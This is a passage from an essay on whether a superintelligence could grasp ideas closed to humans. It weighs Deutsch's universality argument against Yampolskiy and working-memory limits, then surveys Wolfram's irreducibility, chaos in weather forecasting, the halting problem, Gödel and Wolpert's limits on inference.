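The universal machine's own table of rules never changes, and a bigger job only requires more tape and time. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, such a machine can carry out any explicit procedure.

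Very simple systems can be universal. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, give the example of Rule 110, which acts on a row of black and white cells. A cell is black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are black. With the right starting row, this rule can carry out any computation. According to *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), language models are universal too, and training them on ordinary language makes it easier to access the procedures they can carry out.

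Turing modelled his machine on a person. As Rule and Piantadosi explain, a "computer" was then someone who calculated with pencil and paper, and the paper became the machine's tape. So a patient person with enough paper can do whatever the universal machine can.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes the reply at length. If Rees means that brains lack speed and memory, then computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If he means that people lack something that no automation could supply, Deutsch thinks he is just claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". We can set out the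 argument like this:

1. A universal machine can carry out any explicit procedure, given enough memory and time.
2. People can do whatever a universal machine can do.
3. People can get the memory and speed they lack from external aids.
4. People can also create explanations, and this ability is universal: a mind that has it can reach any explanation there is.
5. To say that part of the world is explicable only to superhumans is to say that it is not explicable at all.
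6. So no explanation is closed to people, and an AI could only be faster or hold more.

The claim about universal machines is the least likely to be wrong. Some questions cannot be answered by any procedure, but this limit applies to every universal machine, so a superintelligence would have no advantage in answering them.

People are universal only if they have unlimited external memory, such as paper. One participant in the online discussion objects that a universal machine has infinite memory, which no human has. Another replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by a supporter, likewise treats memory and speed as the only limits and says that people can always add more of both. I think this reply is good enough for comparing humans with a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be finite too.

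The claim that explaining is a universal ability has much less support. Hall distinguishes formal computational universality from a hypothetical universality in learning, which would let a program improve itself without limit. Turing proved that universal machines exist, but nobody has proved anything similar about explaining. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper about how researchers explain the workings of neural networks, states a version of Deutsch's claim as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within "some explanatory complexity class". The paper leaves these classes for others to define and doesn't argue that the conjecture is true. The conjecture would fail if machines relied on concepts closed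 to humans, which the paper calls alien.

Deutsch is also more tentative than his conclusion suggests. He describes his claim that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer as a "guess", and accepts that there could be levels of universality between AI and a universal explainer. He sees no good reason to believe in such levels because the relevant abilities seem to have arrived together in humans, but humans are only one case.

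The comparison with the supernatural depends on what Deutsch means by a good explanation. According to *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, he means one that accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone has gone to the underworld is easy to vary, since a different god leaving for a different reason would explain winter equally well. Explaining the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis leaves little room for such changes, and it implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons.

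This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that only superhumans could explain a particular mystery, but it does not show that no such explanations exist. A theory that only a superintelligence understood could be as hard to vary as the explanation of the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, and people could check its predictions. Deutsch would reply that such a theory must be within human reach, but that relies on the claim that the ability to explain is universal.

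### Following a procedure without understanding it

If a superintelligence proved a theorem and wrote the proof as a billion tiny steps, software could check it. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes how proof assistants such as Lean put mathematical claims and proofs into a form that a small, trusted core program can certify.

Suppose a person does the program's work by hand. She compares each step with a book of permitted moves and writes down whether it is allowed. At one step per second, without sleep, she finishes in about 32 years. If she made no mistakes, she has excellent evidence that the theorem is true. But she may not know what the theorem is about, let alone why it is true, which of its assumptions matter most, or whether a similar theorem holds in a nearby case.

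She could stop and study the steps, look for patterns and name recurring parts of the proof. That might lead to understanding, but the checking procedure doesn't include this extra work, and Turing's result does not guarantee that it will succeed.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expects that a computer may soon verify a proof of an important theorem without anyone being able to explain how the proof works. A public database of mathematical problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a report co-written by the mathematician Maryna Viazovska, similarly distinguishes code that a proof checker accepts from code that people can read, maintain and reuse.

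Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's view that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. To pass this test, a person has to write the procedure. The woman who checks the proof follows a procedure someone else wrote, as a computer would, so her checking doesn't pass Knuth's test. The test therefore doesn't support Deutsch here, although it sounds as if it would.

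One participant in the online discussion makes the same point about his childhood. In kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, so he could perform any computational operation. But he would not have known why he was doing it, and if he had forgotten the rules, he could not have worked them out again.

Deutsch also mentions the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following detailed instructions. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of person, instructions and paper understands Chinese even though the person does not. That reply would not help Deutsch, because if a person and a vast library together carry out a superintelligence's thinking, the system may understand the result while the person does not.

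Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding, so his argument needs a separate claim about explanations. Rule and Piantadosi try to connect the two by arguing that human minds can synthesise, execute and even analyse effectively any computation. They point out that people learn universal programming languages and reason about what programs do. This is good evidence that people can analyse many programs, but weaker evidence that they could analyse any program, because people learn programming from examples that at least some people can understand.

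Rule and Piantadosi also argue that if the mind is a computation, every concept is a computation too, so a universal system can already express every concept. But a person might have the basic operations needed to build a missing concept and still have no way of finding the right combination, just as knowing the alphabet doesn't help a novelist think of a plot. McGinn could also reject the assumption that concepts are nothing more than computations.

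### When "in principle" means trillions of years

Suppose a problem involves 100 yes-or-no choices and only one combination solves it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A person who checked one per second would need about 4 × 10²² years to check them all, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ per second would need about 40,000 years.

| Speed | Time to check 2¹⁰⁰ combinations | Choices it could search completely in a year |
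|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 4 × 10²² years | about 25 |
| 10¹⁸ per second | 40,000 years | about 85 |

Both searchers could solve the problem in principle, but not within a human lifetime. With only 70 choices, the machine would finish in about 20 minutes, while the person would still need trillions of years. Although they follow the same procedure, only the machine could solve this smaller problem in practice.

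The last column also shows that extra speed helps little with blind search. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine that is 10¹⁸ times as fast can handle only about 60 more choices. A superintelligence that relied on searching would soon face the same difficulty as the person, so it would also need better ideas.

A good idea can replace an enormous search. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, someone could spend years trying and failing to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. Yet a child can follow the proof that no arrangement works. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, but the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

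In computer science, the P ≠ NP conjecture, as Charlesworth paraphrases it, is that some problems have a quick method for checking a proposed solution but no quick method for finding one. A method is quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Charlesworth describes decades of failure to find quick methods for solving a well-known set of practical problems as abundant evidence for the conjecture.

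The asymmetry between finding an explanation and understanding it partly supports Deutsch. A superintelligence might need vast resources to find an explanation that people might never have found themselves but could learn in an afternoon. The difficult cases are explanations that remain enormous even after someone has found them.

### Yampolskiy's argument about limited minds

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that a superintelligence would have many explanations like that. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls a decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. He accepts that people may belong to the same class of machine as a superintelligence if both have infinite time, but argues that in practice people behave like a weaker class.

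Computer scientists rank machines by the kinds of pattern they can recognise. The weakest in the usual ranking have a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. Suppose that such a machine has 100 states and must check whether a row of opening brackets is as long as the row of closing brackets that follows it. There are 101 numbers of opening brackets from 0 to 100, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. The machine will treat those two the same from then on, so it will get some cases wrong. It could get every case right if it had a tape to count on.

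Yampolskiy compares people, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that can hold a trillion. The machine's memory would still be finite, but to an unaided person it would be effectively infinite. He concludes that people would not understand some of the machine's explanations, just as a machine without a tape fails to match brackets.

However, the limited machine in this comparison needs a tape, and people already have paper and computers to serve as one. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strongest against unaided humans. For people with these aids, the obstacle is usually time, which can still put an explanation out of reach. A person who read one step per second would need about 32,000 years to read an explanation with a trillion steps.

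Yampolskiy gives another reason for pessimism, using the example of an AI that decides on mortgages from 100 facts about each applicant. If it explains a refusal by the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed, but if it reports all 100 along with the workings of its network, the explanation is accurate but useless. This standard for explanation is too high. People understand why a gas presses on its container without tracking every molecule, because most of the details make no difference to the answer. Yampolskiy himself says that a second AI would also struggle to explain the first one's decisions, as his standard implies, so the example does not show that a superintelligence would understand something that people could not.

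Yampolskiy also suggests that people could not understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ measures how a person scores relative to other people, not how much intelligence a concept requires.

### Ideas too large to hold in mind

Aids can store an idea with hundreds of parts, but a person still has to think about it. Yampolskiy's figure of seven items goes back to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Since Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, many psychologists have preferred a figure of about four, because people in the older experiments could often rehearse or group the items.

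An item can itself be a group, which psychologists call a chunk. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once and so can't directly form a concept that needs six. It can still form the concept by grouping the six symbols into two sets of three, naming each set, and combining the two names. If each chunk could hold four others, four levels of chunks would cover 4⁴ = 256 elements, and a person would never have to hold more than four things in mind at once.

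Chunking need not remove anything from the description, since the person can always unpack a chunk, but they may lose sight of how everything fits together. It works best when the combined effect of a group's members on everything outside the group is easy to summarise. For example, astronomers can calculate Jupiter's orbit around the Sun by treating the planet as a single point with a mass and ignoring its storms.

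Understanding a system by grouping its elements is much harder if every element affects every other in its own way. Among 256 elements there are 256 × 255 ÷ 2 = 32,640 pairs. If we divide the elements into 64 groups of four, each group contains six pairs, so only 384 pairs lie within a group. The other 32,256, or almost 99 per cent, run between groups. If the effects between groups have no simple summary, naming the groups will not help much.

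A defender of universality can reply that no computation requires anyone to take in hundreds of things at once. Turing's machine can carry out any computation while reading one square at a time. A person with notes could go through all 32,640 pairs in about nine hours, at one per second. That is correct, but the person could still miss the reason for the result, just as the woman checking the proof could after examining every step.

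Here too, the test is whether the person can answer new questions about the whole. If she can, even slowly and with her notes, the concept is at most aid-bound. Limits on working memory are therefore good reason to expect that some concepts are aid-bound, but they do not show that any are closed.

### Whether universality begins at some IQ

People who debate superintelligence on internet forums often test the claim that human minds are universal by asking which humans it covers. One commenter wrote that a human with enough motivation, resources and time could grasp anything. Another asked whether that was true of someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. If universality begins at some score, defenders of the claim have to explain why it begins there and why ten more points would add only speed. If it comes in degrees, a superintelligence might have more of it than the cleverest human.

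Some defenders replied that nearly anyone could learn what the best mathematicians know, though most people would need far too long. Others compared people who could not learn it to a broken laptop, whose failure doesn't show that computers in general aren't universal. They also expected any threshold for universality to lie near the human range, since humans developed science only recently in evolutionary terms.

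A sharp threshold is conceivable. Among the simple rules for rows of cells, Rule 110 is universal while the rule that turns every cell white is not, and this difference need not correspond to any test score. So the demand for an exact IQ does not refute Deutsch, but the comparison with computers doesn't establish that there is a threshold for explaining.

The replies also make the claim very hard to test, since a defender can blame any failure on the teaching, the time allowed or a fault in the learner's brain. A fair test would give willing people as much paper, tutoring and time as they wanted. If the number who could solve new problems kept rising, that would support universality. If it levelled off while many were still trying hard, that would count against universality as a claim about individuals, though a better course might still change the result. Inventing a theory would need a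 separate test, because far more people can learn quantum mechanics than could have discovered it.

Deutsch could claim universality for humanity as a whole rather than for individuals. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another online essay, agrees that people with computers, and people in organisations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but adds that institutions and human-computer combinations also have blind spots. Universality for humanity would also be a different claim, since a society might use a theory successfully even if no member understood it.

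### How hard ideas become ordinary

The best evidence for Deutsch's side is that difficult ideas have become easy. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in 20 equations with 20 unknowns. Oliver Heaviside later rewrote its core as four equations using vectors, which represent three components with one symbol. Physics students now routinely learn these four equations, with brains no larger than those of Maxwell's contemporaries but with better chunks and notation.

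Tao describes how this happens in mathematics. The first proof of a result is rarely the best. Over time, mathematicians state the result in its natural generality, find the right proof, connect it to neighbouring results and put it into textbooks. He calls this process canonicalization and regards it as probably the most valuable part of doing mathematics. Many applications become feasible only afterwards, and AI systems learn from the theories it has produced.

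People might completely fail to understand a superintelligence's theory at first, yet their great-grandchildren might learn it at school. A defender of universality can add that the machine could help by finding the notation, examples and intermediate concepts that would otherwise take people generations. This seems to me a strong reason not to infer from early failure that a theory is permanently beyond human minds. It is weaker evidence for full universality, because the ideas that became easy may have been the ones that suited human minds.

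Canonicalization is also slow. Tao thinks AI tools can do least to speed up this stage because it requires broad agreement among people. He expects AI-generated proofs to accumulate faster than mathematicians can absorb them. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity could absorb 1,000 new theories a year and a superintelligence produced 1,000 a day. People could understand any one theory they chose, as Deutsch claims, but they would understand at most about one in 365.

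## Limits on prediction and proof for a mind of any size

A superintelligence could not predict everything or prove every mathematical truth, however much memory and speed it had. These limits apply to every mind, unlike the human limits that McGinn and Yampolskiy describe. The limit that matters most to Wolfram is computational irreducibility, which he came to by studying cellular automata. These are simple rules, such as Rule 110, for updating rows of black and white cells. Some of the rules allow a distant step to be calculated without working through all the steps before it, but for others nobody has found such a shortcut.

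### Jumping ahead in Rule 90

Under Rule 90, a cell is black at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is black now. If row 0 has a single black cell, at position 0, then the black cells in row 1 are at −1 and 1, and those in row 2 are at −2 and 2. Position 0 is white in row 2 because both its neighbours were black in row 1.

We can find the colour of a later cell without filling in the rows before it, by counting the paths that reach it from the starting cell. Each black cell in effect passes its colour one place left and one place right in the next row, so a path takes one step left or right per row. Two paths that reach the same cell cancel, so a cell is black if an odd number of paths reach it.

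A path to position *n* in row *t* must take *k* = (*t* + *n*)/2 steps to the right. If *t* + *n* is odd, no path reaches the cell and it is white. Otherwise, the number of paths is the binomial coefficient "*t* choose *k*", which counts the ways to choose which *k* of the *t* steps go right. *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram's 2002 book about simple programs, gives the resulting formula, in which the cell is black exactly when this number is odd.

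For position 2 in row 6, *k* = (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and there are 15 ways to choose four steps out of six. Since 15 is odd, the cell is black. The online encyclopedia MathWorld lists this row as 1000100010001, with 1 for black. Position 2 is the ninth digit, which is a 1.

The binomial coefficient is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *k* has a 1 in the same place in *t*, so we don't need to calculate it for distant rows. For the cell 48,576 places to the right of centre in row 1,000,000, *k* is 524,288, or 2¹⁹, which has a single 1 in binary. One million also has a 1 in that place, so the cell is black. This check takes about 20 comparisons of digits, whereas filling in all the rows would take about a trillion cell updates.

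### Why the shortcut fails for Rule 30

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell's next colour is black if exactly one of these conditions is true: its left neighbour is black; at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111 (1 is black and 0 is white), so the centre column begins black, black, white, black.

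Counting paths doesn't work for Rule 30 because the effects of different cells can't be added up separately. They can in Rule 90, where two black neighbours always cancel. In the "at least one" part of Rule 30, two black cells count the same as one, so the effect of each depends on the other. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, writes the rule as *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr*, where *p*, *q* and *r* are the three cells from left to right and only whether the total is odd matters. Without the term *qr*, it would be Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like Rule 90's.

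The centre column of Rule 30 looks random. In the first billion steps it has 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. Wolfram ran many statistical tests on it and found no significant departure from randomness, and he failed to train a neural network to predict it. The obvious way to find the *n*th cell is to run the rule, which takes about *n*² cell updates. One of his three prize questions is whether every method needs a number of steps at least proportional to *n*. He strongly suspects the answer is yes, but a proof would have to cover all possible methods, including ones nobody has thought of.

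Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur project page, listed all three questions as open in October 2026, though there had been progress on related ones. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column ever settles permanently on one colour. It is still unknown whether a column could end up alternating between black and white. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine with a fixed number of states that reads *n* in binary, last digit first, would need at least 8,191 states to give the right colour every time. This rules out a very simple shortcut based on digits, but a more complicated shortcut could still exist.

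### What irreducibility means

Computational irreducibility, the lack of any general shortcut to a process's outcome, is hard to define precisely. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that any single outcome has a fast program that just prints it, so the definition has to cover a whole series of outcomes. It also can't require every method to go through exactly the same states as the process, because a program could calculate slightly different states at each step and convert the last one into the right answer without really taking a shortcut.

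Irreducibility concerns the number of steps in a process, not the time they take. A superintelligence with fast hardware could therefore simulate a slow irreducible process and have the answer long before the process finished. It could not do this for every process, because it has no general way to find out what its own computer will do before the computer does it.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a small factor, which grows only as the square of the logarithm of the problem's size, *n*. They start from a theorem that some functions take more time to compute than others. For example, a machine can compute some functions in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*². If a universal machine could run every program much faster, it would compute some of these functions in less time than the theorem allows.

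However, a universal machine can also run Rule 90, which has a shortcut. The proof shows that no speed-up works for all programs, but it doesn't show which programs have shortcuts. This is why researchers disagree about whether Rule 110, which is universal, is irreducible. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) treats irreducibility as following easily from universality, while *Explaining Emergence* (2023) uses a stricter definition and says that nobody has rigorously shown that Rule 110 meets it. Even proving that Rule 30 is universal would not settle Wolfram's prize question, because that question concerns a single starting row.

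### Wolfram's account of larger brains

Even Rule 30 has regular parts. Every diagonal line of cells parallel to the right-hand edge of its pattern repeats, with a period that is a power of two. Anyone who knows a diagonal's cycle can look up the colour of its cell in a distant row. Wolfram uses the term "pocket of reducibility" for this kind of regularity, which allows a shortcut inside an otherwise irreducible process. This one is little help in predicting the centre column, because the centre cell lies on a deeper diagonal with each new row, and the 54th diagonal already takes 4,194,304 rows to repeat.

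In his 2025 essay, Wolfram argues that brains depend on pockets of reducibility. An animal takes in a huge amount of sensory information and must decide what to do next without time to simulate the world in detail. It can do this because the world has regularities. A concept such as "rock" captures one of them and lets people ignore most of the differences between rocks. Wolfram sees scientific progress as the discovery of more and more such pockets.

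A larger brain could hold more concepts. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, and a larger brain might use millions. Wolfram notes that neural networks can already have millions of clusters of internal activity that might count as concepts, most of which have no human word. He is unsure how many would be useful outside their particular place in the network.

With more concepts, a larger brain could say in one word what now takes a long phrase, though people who use specialised jargon already find that this can make it harder to say something slightly different. More working memory would let it follow more deeply nested phrases. It could also build more layers of abstraction. People went from counting things to numbers, then to algebra, then to functions that operate on other functions, and a larger brain might routinely go further. If it knew many specialised fields at once, it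 might also notice analogies between them that no single person knows enough to see.

Wolfram is less clear about whether people could learn the results. In his experience, most higher abstractions turn out to use familiar patterns of reasoning. People now need only education to understand programming ideas that seemed obscure when he began designing computer languages. But he suspects that finding a way through a large network of pockets sometimes requires a brain with more computational ability. If he is right, a superintelligence would have many learnable concepts and probably some aid-bound ones, in the terms used earlier, but his view gives no particular reason to expect closed ones.

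No finite brain would ever finish understanding the world. Any language with a finite set of basic concepts leaves things out, and the world is full of irreducible processes, so it will keep producing surprises that the existing concepts don't describe. A larger brain might find many pockets of reducibility that humans have missed, but there would still be more.

Wolfram pictures a mind as occupying a region of what he calls the ruliad, the result of carrying out all possible computations and following all the ways they are entangled with one another. A larger mind occupies a larger region, but he thinks a mind that grew to span the whole ruliad would no longer be a mind. A brain works by leaving most things out and arriving at one decision, and Wolfram also thinks it needs a single thread of experience. Something that included every computation would leave nothing out and would have no particular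 point of view or course of action.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

The account combines theorems with much more speculative claims.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Rule 90 has a shortcut for every cell | Proved |
| Rule 110 can carry out any computation | Proved |
| No method greatly speeds up every program on a universal machine | Proved |
| The centre column of Rule 30 has no shortcut | Open in October 2026 |
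| Almost every process that is not obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as any other | Wolfram's hypothesis |
| Irreducible processes always contain infinitely many pockets of reducibility | Clear in cases such as Rule 30, where each diagonal is one; a hypothesis if the pockets have to be useful |
| A larger brain would hold more concepts and reach higher abstractions | Extrapolation from animals and neural networks |
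| The ruliad underlies physical reality | Wolfram's hypothesis |

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost all processes reach it unless they are obviously simple. On Wolfram Science, the book's website, he says he believes that an overwhelming fraction of systems with complex behaviour are universal. If so, a human with paper, a superintelligence and perhaps a turbulent river can all carry out the same computations. As with Turing's universal machine, this does not settle how long they would take or whether any of them would understand the result.

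In his 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the principle seemed to express what theoretical computer scientists already believed, and that it was unclear why it should tell them more than their usual methods did. He also objected that the known way of making Rule 110 imitate another machine could take exponentially more steps than the machine itself. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods answered that objection in 2006 by finding a much more efficient method.

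Aaronson's review, published before Wolfram introduced the ruliad, argued that Wolfram's earlier deterministic model of physics could not fit both special relativity and the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts between distant particles. Wolfram now describes quantum physics with histories that branch and merge, so the objection does not apply directly to his current ideas. It is still a reason to want more than the general picture before accepting that reality is made of computations.

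In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld question how much irreducibility matters for science. They look for simpler rules that describe cellular automata on a larger scale. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose we divide its cells into groups of three, count a group as black only if all three cells are black, and look at every third step. The groups then exactly follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. So we can predict how the large black regions shrink without tracking the small details.

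They found a larger-scale description for 240 of the 256 simplest rules. Some of these descriptions are not very informative. One for Rule 110, for example, tracks only a five-cell pattern that never appears after the starting row. They found nothing for the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, and did not know whether the reason was a lack of computing power or something deeper. Their results are good evidence against the idea that scientists can't predict anything useful about an irreducible process. The results also fit well with Wolfram's account of brains, which depends on simplifications like these.

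### How little better measurements help

A weather forecaster with perfect equations and unlimited computing power could still predict only so far ahead. Forecasts start from measurements, which are never exact, and small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system like the atmosphere.

Suppose that a forecast's error grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) each day, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 1 on some scale. An error that starts at δ is δeᵗ after *t* days, so it reaches 1 after ln(1/δ) days. With a starting error of 0.001, the forecast lasts ln(1,000), or 6.9 days. Measurements a thousand times better reduce the starting error to 0.000001, and the forecast lasts 13.8 days. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about seven days.

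More generally, if errors grow at a rate λ per day and the largest tolerable error is Δ, the forecast lasts

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates λ at about 0.3 to 0.5 for AI weather models, which gives longer forecasts but the same pattern.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days at λ = 1 | Extra days at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 5.8 |
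| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 17.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8 | 34.5 |

Even if a superintelligence knew the position of every parcel of air to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, an error that grew by a factor of e each day would reach 1,000 kilometres after about 37 days.

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the smallest errors in physics-based simulations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. They call this the "real" butterfly effect. If the first thousandfold improvement added seven days to the forecast and each further one added half as much as the last, all the improvements together would never add more than 14 days.

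Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models lack this effect, although they often forecast better than physics-based ones. They traced both facts to the training data, which leave out fast, small-scale changes. In a simplified test system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on the full data. The first network had learned how the fast variables usually affect the slow ones without picking up their rapidly growing errors. This is a good practical example of a pocket of reducibility, because the coarser description gives the better forecast.

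The limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts may not be final, though. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened in 2020. The forecasts then kept some skill for about 33 days. But finding those starting conditions required knowing the later weather, and nobody yet knows whether forecasters could find them in time. The adjusted conditions also helped a second AI model much less, so part of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

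### Superintelligence without omniscience

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an AI Impacts essay, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue against the common assumption that a superintelligence would know everything. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces at work, and so was uncertain of nothing. They reply that such an intellect would need perfect measurements, which don't seem to be possible in our universe. Heat and quantum effects introduce small uncertainties that no amount of intelligence can remove, and chaos makes them large. A superintelligence might therefore be only slightly better than people in some areas, because no one can be very good at them.

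Much about chaotic systems remains predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but people know roughly how often it rains there. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that humans have missed. Statistical prediction does not always work, though, because in some systems the statistics change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. They think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable because individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people in detail over a long time. But a manipulator may not need detailed predictions. Advertisers influence customers without knowing what each one will do, and a sailor who can't forecast every gust can still hold a course by correcting the boat as it drifts.

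### What the halting problem and Gödel's theorems rule out

Other limits would remain even if every measurement were perfect. The best known comes from Turing's halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can give the right answer in every case. Suppose one could, and call it H. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever, and if it is no, D stops. D therefore does the opposite of H's answer when given its own text. This makes H wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

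This rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still settle many cases. Aaronson's review mentions the example of Turing machines with five states and two symbols. In 2002, nobody knew the largest number of steps that such a machine could take before stopping, if it started on a blank tape. The longest-running machine known to stop took 47,176,870 steps. There are about 17 trillion such machines, and the difficulty was proving that those that had not yet stopped never would. In 2024, an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that 47,176,870 is the maximum. Its members found methods that settled most of the machines and wrote separate proofs for about a dozen harder ones.

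A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's theorems apply to any formal system that is consistent, contains basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. The first theorem, in its modern form, is that there is a statement of arithmetic that such a system can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

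The halting problem shows why there must be gaps in what a formal system can prove. Suppose that a system proved only true statements and could prove, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. To find out whether a program stops, we could run it while also searching through all the system's proofs one by one. Eventually either the program would stop or we would find a proof that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such system can exist. It follows, as Zwirn and Delahaye state, that for every formal system there is a machine that never halts although the system has no proof of this.

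Stefan O'Rear built a Turing machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and stops only if it finds one. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove that it does.

If a formal system cannot prove a true statement of arithmetic, someone can add an axiom that makes it provable, though the larger system will have unprovable truths of its own. Gödel's theorems therefore do not identify a truth that no mind could ever know. A superintelligence could keep adding axioms indefinitely, but it would need some reason to trust them, and no program it followed could produce all the truths of arithmetic without also producing falsehoods.

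### Wolpert's theorems on inference devices

In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), Wolpert proved limits on any device that answers questions about the world, whether by calculating, measuring or remembering. He describes a device by its setup and the yes-or-no answer it gives. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

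Every device fails to infer some quantity. For example, no device can correctly answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether its answer to that very question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". The argument doesn't depend on the device's memory or speed, or on the laws of physics, so improving the device doesn't help.

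Another theorem shows that two devices, A and B, cannot both infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently. If they could, someone could set up A to report whether B's answer is "yes" and, at the same time, set up B to report whether A's answer is "no". The two answers would then have to match because of A's setup and differ because of B's, which is impossible.

Two superintelligences therefore could not both perfectly predict everything, including each other, even in a world without chaos. But the theorems do not show that any fact is unknowable to every observer. Someone watching the first device can see which answer it gives, and A may be able to infer B's answers as long as B cannot infer A's.

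### From limits on prediction to limits on understanding

A superintelligence could run into the same limits as people and still understand something fundamentally new, because understanding something doesn't require being able to predict it or to prove every truth about it. Meteorologists can't say what the weather will be on a given day next year, but they can explain why not. They also meet the definition of understanding used earlier, because they can answer new questions, such as how much a better satellite would improve forecasts, or how far ahead forecasts would be reliable on a planet where errors grew twice as fast.

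Chaos and undecidability were once new concepts. Laplace had neither, although he knew a great deal about mechanics and probability. A superintelligence might also form new concepts that make sense of whole classes of unpredictable systems, without becoming any better at predicting a particular one.

Some limits also affect understanding. Suppose someone asks why a particular cell far down the centre column of Rule 30 is black. If there is no shortcut, the only full explanation may be the entire calculation. As with the billion-step proof, a person could check it without seeing any reason for the result. A superintelligence would not understand the result any better, because there would be no simpler reason to find.

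This may be the usual situation. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that most sequences of 0s and 1s have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs with fewer than *k* binary digits, so fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than ten digits. The sequences that scientists meet are much more orderly, which is why science is possible.

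A superintelligence also could not always tell whether it had found the deepest pattern in its data. No program can compute the length of the shortest description for every sequence, so a mind that had searched for a million years might still be missing a simple explanation. Irreducibility gives some reason to expect that there will always be more to understand. These theorems don't establish whether humans could understand it too.

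## Why a larger mind thinks more slowly

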